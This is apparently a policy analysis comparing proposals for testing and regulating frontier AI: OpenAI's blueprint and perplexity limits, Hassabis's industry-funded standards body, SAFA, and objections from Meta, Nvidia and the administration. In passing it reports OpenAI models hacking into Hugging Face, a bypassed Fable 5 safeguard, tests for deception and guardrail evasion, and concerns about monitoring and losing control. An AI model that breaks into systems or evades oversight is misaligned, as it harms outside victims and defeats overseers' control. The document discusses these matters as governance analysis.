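Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review every alert about biological weapons. An auditor would check whether they did. CAISI would test whether the developer's next model can still help someone make such a weapon. A periodic assessor might find that an unreleased model, which the auditor and CAISI had no reason to examine, already does much of the company's research.

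The periodic assessment is the only one of the three that clearly covers models the developer never plans to sell. An assessor might have found the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in if they had happened to visit at the right time.

Khan questions whether certified private assessors are needed. The US government uses outside assessors for cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government scientists could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than anyone could build a new profession of private assessors. OpenAI's plan makes more sense if the number of models and internal deployments grows quickly, which Khan thinks is possible.

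### What CAISI's advice could achieve

If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur break into hospital networks and recommended stronger safeguards, the developer could disagree and release the model anyway. OpenAI argues that disclosure and liability would discourage this. The developer would have to publish the warning and its reasons for rejecting it, where customers, journalists and legislators could read them. It would also have no blanket protection from liability if severe harm followed. The published warning would probably help victims in court, because the developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

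Government purchasing would add some pressure. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided testing would lose those customers. But a model that did badly in its evaluation would still count as evaluated. It is also unclear whether agencies could use a model that was released untested because CAISI had missed its deadline.

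Khan thinks disclosure and liability can work for most of the risks the blueprint covers, but not for catastrophes. A lawsuit can't undo a biological attack, and no company can pay more in damages than it owns. Liability is also the least developed part of the plan. OpenAI doesn't say how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would be a defence. Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one.

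CAISI's advice might have more force in practice than on paper. Mowshowitz expects that if a result came back "flashing red", the national security agencies and the White House would act with or without specific authority, and the developers would take the hint. Some evidence for this came in June, when the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

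That helps OpenAI's case on safety but weakens its case on democracy. An official who improvises a block using some other power has no published criteria to meet. OpenAI dislikes this kind of uncertainty. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, complained that companies were going through federal tests before the government had finished writing the framework for them, and asked for a consistent, repeatable process. A narrow blocking power with written criteria would arguably fit OpenAI's principles better than leaving officials with only informal ways to block.

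### What would happen to state laws

With the federal framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. Lehane argued that states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews, or in effect make national security decisions for the whole country, because they lack the federal government's expertise and access to classified systems.

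Khan is most worried about the order of events. Congress can override state law in a single vote, while CAISI's tests and the network of assessors will take years to build. California's law is already in force. If Congress overrode it too early, there might be a long period with no working rules at either level. OpenAI does put preemption after the federal framework, but a framework can become law long before anyone can carry it out. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI has begun its compulsory evaluations.

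Mowshowitz would seriously consider trading state rules for federal ones. But he fears that Congress would water the rules down, that the administration would enforce them selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never return to the subject. States would then be unable to fill the gap.

### How OpenAI's position moved from release to development

In the week OpenAI published the blueprint, Altman was in Washington urging Congress not to make companies get federal approval before releasing a model. He asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for government scientists who know about cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. OpenAI already supported compulsory testing in June, but opposed compulsory approval. The blueprint therefore contradicts Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, which interpreted the visit as an argument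 for keeping testing voluntary.

OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules on 9 September was therefore less of a reversal than it may seem. The new demand in Lehane's September statement was for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and offered to start on industry standards without waiting for the government. OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day, including some it had previously declined to support, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind.

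In the statement, Lehane did not ask for a power to block releases. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, which goes further than Lehane's text. The compulsory "gate" that Lehane describes is an internal OpenAI check, which the company's Astra model had to go through before wider use inside the company.

Five days later Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Altman's reason was that the industry's older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. In November OpenAI also agreed to host embedded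 assessors.

In their essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit AI relative to people, and OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

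OpenAI now accepts that evidence about a model should sometimes stop its development, whereas CAISI could not stop development under the June plan. But the decision to stop would rest on standards shared among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and sets no penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's first principle. Lehane had written in September that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it. If that is still the policy, the obvious next step is to say whether CAISI should enforce the thresholds, which OpenAI hasn't done.

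### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI's preferred yardstick for these limits is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

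log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. At one quarter, the figures would be 4 and 1.39. Lower scores mean better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a week before the essay. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. If so, a drop in perplexity can signal new abilities before anyone has devised a test for them. Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity also reflects progress that comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

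*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the passage explaining how the scheme would work. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete advance in monitoring that they must achieve before crossing it. After that, they would agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of such an advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

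The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a starting date. Reuters found that the proposal also didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

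Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of danger, and Pachocki admits several of them. According to Mint's *Explained*, he acknowledges that the score doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.7 whether a model could design a virus or would deceive its developer. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

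Perplexity also mostly doesn't reflect what developers do after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's own graph. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Some of the similarity may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between the two models, but few people would say that they were about equally capable.

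Comparing companies is difficult for a related reason. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and averages 0.69 per token, so it looks much more advanced although it predicts the word equally well. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and it probably is, for instance by scoring each character instead of each token. Cheating may be harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a comment on the post that a developer could worsen its model's score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about.

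OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which answers part of this criticism. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability. It would work best as a trigger for closer testing. A model below the limit could still be dangerous, so it should still undergo other tests.

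It also matters who controls the measurement. Khan warned in June that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous". OpenAI has now offered the industry its own measure, with scores that Diario TI says come from its internal code and that outsiders can't check. Publishing the scores gave competitors useful information, so the offer looks sincere. But CAISI or another outside body would need to run the measurement before anyone could rely on it to hold back a competitor.

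### Altman's preference for an international inspection agency

OpenAI has always presented the federal framework as a step towards international rules. In June Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries and companies access to the technology if they followed the rules. In September he told the UN Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and called on rival countries to cooperate, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*.

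In private, Altman seems to want a stronger body. In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told OpenAI employees about three ways the development of superintelligence might go. According to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, he favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would enforce safety rules, audit models before release and verify compliance at frontier developers worldwide. In another scenario, which he named after Hassabis, the main developers would pool their work in one international consortium. In the last, which he called "terrible", a single company would build AI that improves itself and use its power to shut out everyone else.

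An agency that audits models before release would be stricter than the forum Altman proposed in June, and perhaps stricter than CAISI under the blueprint. But it might not have a veto. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut a programme down. Altman also reportedly told the staff that OpenAI can't risk losing ground to its competitors. That gives OpenAI a reason to want inspections that cover everyone and to avoid slowing down much before they exist.

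## Google DeepMind: a standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis wants a private body, paid for by AI companies and supervised by the federal government, to test frontier models. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Later, a model that failed the tests couldn't be deployed in the United States. The plan could therefore end up stricter than OpenAI's, under which a federal centre only gives advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to set up such a body, but without the government supervision Hassabis asked for.

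### Why Hassabis would have the industry pay

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that a commercial and geopolitical race is pushing AI forward faster than anyone can understand it. Testers can only keep up if they have researchers as good as the companies' and enough computing power to test very large models thoroughly. This would be expensive, and he expects industry to pay for most of it.

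A public agency would struggle to hire good AI engineers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had trouble filling even its top job. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic, though a testing agency has few places to hire from other than the companies it tests.

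A specialist body could also change its tests more often than Congress could realistically amend a law. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter to start with, and replacing any that the best models have largely solved, since a test that every model passes no longer helps identify which models are more dangerous.

Thomas adds the political argument that, since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private non-profit.

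Hassabis's plan would also give developers some predictability. In June the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch because Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral points out that under the plan, testers would have assessed Fable 5 against a published protocol before release, and Anthropic would have fixed later flaws through an agreed process. But the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so an administration could still ignore the process.

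### What the July framework would require

The body would define a frontier model as one that scores above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis's approach avoids a problem with Anthropic's June framework, which would exempt a small company however dangerous its model was. But someone has to run the benchmarks to find out whether the rules apply to a model, and Hassabis doesn't say who would do this for a developer that thinks it is exempt.

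The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas. For models that act as agents, testers would also look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would check some design practices too, including whether a model marks the images it generates and whether people can read its reasoning. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to score well without making it safer. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

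Hassabis's essay asks for a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas doubts that eminent scientists are the right people. The board would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff did the technical work, so its members would need an activist investor's judgment and stubbornness more than a famous research record.

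Developers would share their models "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, although Kahn describes it as the minimum. A developer could therefore comply by handing over a model a week before launch, which may be too little time to test a model that can work on its own for days.

Passing the assessments would become compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis sets no date or criteria for this and doesn't say who would decide. OpenAI's plan to make CAISI's tests compulsory once CAISI is ready has the same weakness.

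The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticised the plan for starting out as voluntary. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for this but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Once passing was compulsory, the body would in effect license models for the US market. It could act without a judge or an imminent catastrophe, both of which Anthropic's October draft bill required. But its power would cover only deployment, so it wouldn't have applied to the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown in development "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide or what would happen to a developer that refused.

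Foreign and open-weight models are harder still. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Thomas would bar cloud companies and other US businesses from offering foreign models that hadn't met the standards, and would keep a registry of approved open-weight models. That would cover most business use, but it wouldn't stop a determined person from using a downloaded copy. Kahn points out that it also wouldn't affect a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

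### Google's more cautious version

A month before the essay, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it, and a federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it and could veto its decisions. Companies that had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the computing threshold in Anthropic's framework, would have to join. A measure of capability would later replace Google's computing threshold. It would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google doesn't include deception or loss of control.

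Independent auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model appropriately. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, so they might easily miss a problem that the developer left out. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO confidentially. Mandatory audits against technical standards might come "in the longer term".

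Google's version is therefore weaker than Hassabis's on testing and weaker than Anthropic's on publication, since Anthropic would let evaluators publish their reviews. It may also be a better guide than Hassabis's essay to what Google would accept. The essay was personal, and he stopped running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He remains chair of Google DeepMind and still campaigns for international standards.

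### How FINRA works, and how well

Both plans are modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of brokerages. Federal securities law gives FINRA its authority and puts it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for its work. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and a brokerage needs its membership to stay in business. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

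The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and can add to or delete from them, although Thomas says it rarely rewrites any. If FINRA proposed a rule that was too lenient on brokerages, the SEC could reject it. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and a public governor can't have a material business relationship with a FINRA member.

Critics think FINRA is still too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A fine of a few million dollars would matter even less to Google than to those firms.

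FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but restricted none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. This is a poor result for a tool meant to warn investors, although SLCG isn't a neutral observer because it advises securities litigation firms, and a slow first year doesn't prove that FINRA would never use the power.

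The evidence in FINRA's favour is less direct. Thomas notes that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. This suggests that legislators find the model workable, but doesn't show how well it protects the public. FINRA's work is also fairly open to outside checks. SLCG based its case on public records of complaints and regulatory actions, but outsiders couldn't do the same with the confidential audit reports that Google proposes.

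### Which parts would work for AI

FINRA's industry funding is easy to copy, but it would carry more risk in AI. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can offend one of them without endangering its budget, whereas a handful of frontier developers would supply most of an AI body's budget. Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

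Compulsory membership is the most important feature of FINRA that a voluntary AI body would lack. A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA ruling can't leave and carry on trading, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary body after a bad test result. Only a statute could bind every frontier developer in the same way, and it would also have to guarantee access to models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that companies currently grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It proposes multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding to access, including access to models the company uses only internally.

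The body would need a government supervisor, partly because American courts don't let a private organisation impose binding rules without government approval. The supervisor could also overrule the body when the body protected its members, and write a rule itself if the body refused to. Thomas would give the supervisor both powers, with deadlines, public comment and court review to stop it from taking over the body's work for political ends.

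The SEC knows how to oversee private regulators, but it may be the wrong supervisor for AI because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge a test for biological weapons. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department. Political control would remain a problem there, particularly if the White House runs the centre directly.

FINRA's example also offers little guidance on secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. An AI body might discover a new way to attack a power grid, and its early access to every company's best model would make it a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish overall ratings, give detailed findings to the developer and classify the most dangerous details, under rules settled before the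 first such discovery.

### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published the framework, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the version carried by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump hadn't yet seen it.

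The plan's supporters hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and technology companies tired of the administration's improvised interventions. Both groups would help set the standards. Officials were in a hurry because Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had set off a fall in AI-related shares. Much remained unclear, including which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Even David Sacks, who later dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, thought the FINRA idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

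The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order failed because it lacked support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

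### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies' answer is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they appear not to have announced a launch or a chief executive.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, ETV Bharat reported. Krishnan had earlier said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". They had also approached Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, about a leading role. 李 names the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg as other candidates for senior posts. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies hadn't contacted everyone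 on the list.

Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would need to deal with conflicts of interest. METR evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI, and SAFA might have to decide whether METR was qualified to do so.

By 李's account, SAFA would:

- support third-party testing before deployment
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises
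- certify independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement CAISI's tests, but the group hadn't agreed how the two bodies would divide the work. Hassabis originally argued that industry money could pay for excellent testers and the computers they need, and much of that argument will no longer apply if SAFA leaves testing to others.

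SAFA also drops the government supervisor and, with it, the route to compulsory testing.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokerages, by law | All frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Three founders; wider membership undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal body, not named | None |
| Testing | Examines its members' conduct | Tests models | Supports outside testing; own tests undecided |
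| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Exclusion of a model from the US market | Not set out |

The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers. SAFA could extend its standards to them if their models became capable enough, but it would have no legal power to make them comply. It isn't clear whether the proposal still includes an independent majority on the board.

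The companies already belong to a voluntary group with a similar purpose, the Frontier Model Forum. Lawfare pointed out in April that the Forum lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and SAFA would lack them too. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, explained in TechCentral why this matters.

 

Wheeler believes that international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that government must have the final say over standards, because developers have already weakened some of their own safety commitments.

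SAFA could still help outsiders compare companies by setting common rules for reporting incidents, and Congress could later adopt standards that had worked. Thomas describes a way to add some government oversight without waiting for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, CAISI could approve the standards the developers wrote, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that met them. Developers that sell little to the government would have less reason to join.

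### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft has endorsed Hassabis's idea without publicly committing to SAFA. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the essay important and said the aim should be to encourage innovation while avoiding "any one model drop that breaks the world". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also supported it. But Microsoft isn't one of SAFA's three founders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* doesn't list it among the six companies that signed the White House Accord. Its firmest known commitment to outside testing is its agreement in May to share unreleased models with CAISI.

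Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the framework thoughtful and "a good starting point for discussions". In June he had responded to the push for an AI regulator by joking about what to call it. xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum and isn't a founder of SAFA, but Musk signed the Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

In September, Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the necessary experts and computers, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on each other in return for the same treatment, and each would have to show its unreleased models to its competitors. Thomas would instead use this rivalry inside a self-regulatory body. Any rule burdens some developers more than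 others, so at least one company would usually want the body to enforce it.

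## The case for voluntary testing and against a mandate

Meta, Nvidia and the Trump administration oppose compulsory testing, but not outside testing itself. Meta says it already uses outside evaluators, Nvidia has signed a promise to work with one, and the administration runs its own testing programme. All three think developers already have good reasons to be careful, and that new rules would slow American companies down for little benefit.

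### Meta: each developer answers for its own models

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace. He wrote that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as it can train its models safely, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

In Zuckerberg's view, companies' incentive to make AI safe comes partly from customers, who won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment (making models do what people intend) will lose business. It also comes from the "significant" liability a company faces if its models cause harm. His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months to improve its safety and security, without first asking rivals to do the same. Thomas (2026) adds in *Zuckerberg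 rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Meta's AI division uses independent evaluators in several areas. Zuckerberg called this "industry best practice" and said other labs could simply do it too.

The argument about market pressure from customers works for faults that they notice. An assistant that deletes the wrong files won't stay popular for long. The argument is much weaker when someone else suffers the harm. Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use the OpenAI models that broke into it, and one of them was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Some customers would also prefer a model that helps with dangerous requests. Muse was a consumer product close to launch, where market pressure should be strongest.

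Liability covers more of these cases, but it comes late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. If the allegations were true, very popular products harmed their users for years before the company agreed to pay.

Nobody yet knows how much liability AI companies face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This uncertainty might make a cautious company more careful, but a company racing its competitors could just as easily bet on winning in court.

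*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had the same customers and courts to worry about as Meta, so its failure shows that the incentives Zuckerberg describes aren't always enough, although one case doesn't refute his argument.

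### Nvidia: the warnings lack scientific ground

Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the warnings themselves. He said in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* that there is a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had written that AI developers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang called such predictions "not grounded in science" and said that scaring people is "irresponsible".

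Huang also thinks existing law is sufficient. Product liability law and the laws against breaking into computers already apply to AI companies, and he wants the government to use those first. He calls speed versus safety "a false choice". He thinks a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

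Huang is right that nobody has scientifically established a probability of extinction, but that applies to an estimate of 0% too. The case for outside testing doesn't depend on extinction, because the tests cover abilities such as hacking, and models had already hacked real companies. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour the same week that Huang spoke to CBS News. If the warnings lack good evidence, independent testing is one of the more obvious ways to get it.

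Existing law has gaps too. The main federal anti-hacking statute mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and a developer whose model escapes during a test probably didn't intend a break-in. Product liability law is hard to apply to a model that isn't a product yet.

Huang said on a podcast in September that if labs insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He was probably challenging the labs to prove they meant it. Taken literally, his proposal would require someone who can tell when a lab has lost control, and a legal power to close the lab, which is a stronger power than any of the developers has asked for.

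Huang has also suggested that AI leaders who call for a slowdown have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. The suspicion is reasonable, though it would take evidence to show whether such rules would protect large companies. But a slowdown would also hurt sales of Nvidia's chips, and demand for those chips has made the company worth $5.3 trillion. Huang answers that Nvidia would lose value if the industry's products weren't safe. Everyone in this dispute has money at stake, so their motives can't show who is right.

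### The administration: a mandate would cost America its lead

President Trump's main argument is about competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he has said, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At the launch of a government AI tool on 29 September, he said working with President Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, the Daily Sabah reported. Two weeks earlier, he had called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

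The worry about China is serious if AI really does speed up its own development, because short delays to each model could then add up to a long one. But the delay from a testing mandate would depend on its design. The administration's own voluntary programme can take up to 30 days. A compulsory test of the same length would not further delay a company that already takes part, and the company could keep training its next model during the test. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a pause, or against Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait before a model may help build its successor, than against testing.

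Amodei said in September that businesses use perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that AI could already provide, so they would have plenty to do while frontier development slowed. This argument addresses the economic side of the race but not the military side.

The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its argument. Last December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, although Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits. If the lead is too fragile for a month of testing, selling better chips to Chinese competitors seems at least as risky.

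Trump also objected on practical grounds, telling reporters after the September meeting, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The government's own testers had already tested models more than 40 times by May, though that doesn't show whether their tests are good enough to decide if a model should be released.

The administration's National Policy Framework for AI would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Outside testing would then depend almost entirely on what developers agreed to.

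### Free speech and trade secrets

A mandate might also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably exceeded that limit by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A frontier developer could similarly argue that requiring it to publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is compels speech. This objection applies more strongly to the public risk estimates in Anthropic's June framework than to a rule that only lets inspectors run tests.

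The other difficulty is trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held to be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data. The government may therefore owe compensation if it discloses them after promising secrecy. But the Court also held that a company has little claim to compensation if it knew the terms when it submitted its data in return for permission to sell its product. A law that stated in advance what the government would publish, and allowed redactions as Anthropic and OpenAI propose, would probably survive a legal challenge. These cases affect how Congress should write a mandate but don't obviously rule one out.

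### What the companies promised in the White House Accord

The opponents' main alternative to a mandate is the Accord of 29 September, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Zuckerberg of Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, and neither did the heads of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

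The signatories adopted Zuckerberg's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
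2. an internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The first commitment covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models like OpenAI's prototype. The Accord is better on this point than the plans the developers published in June and July, which focused on release.

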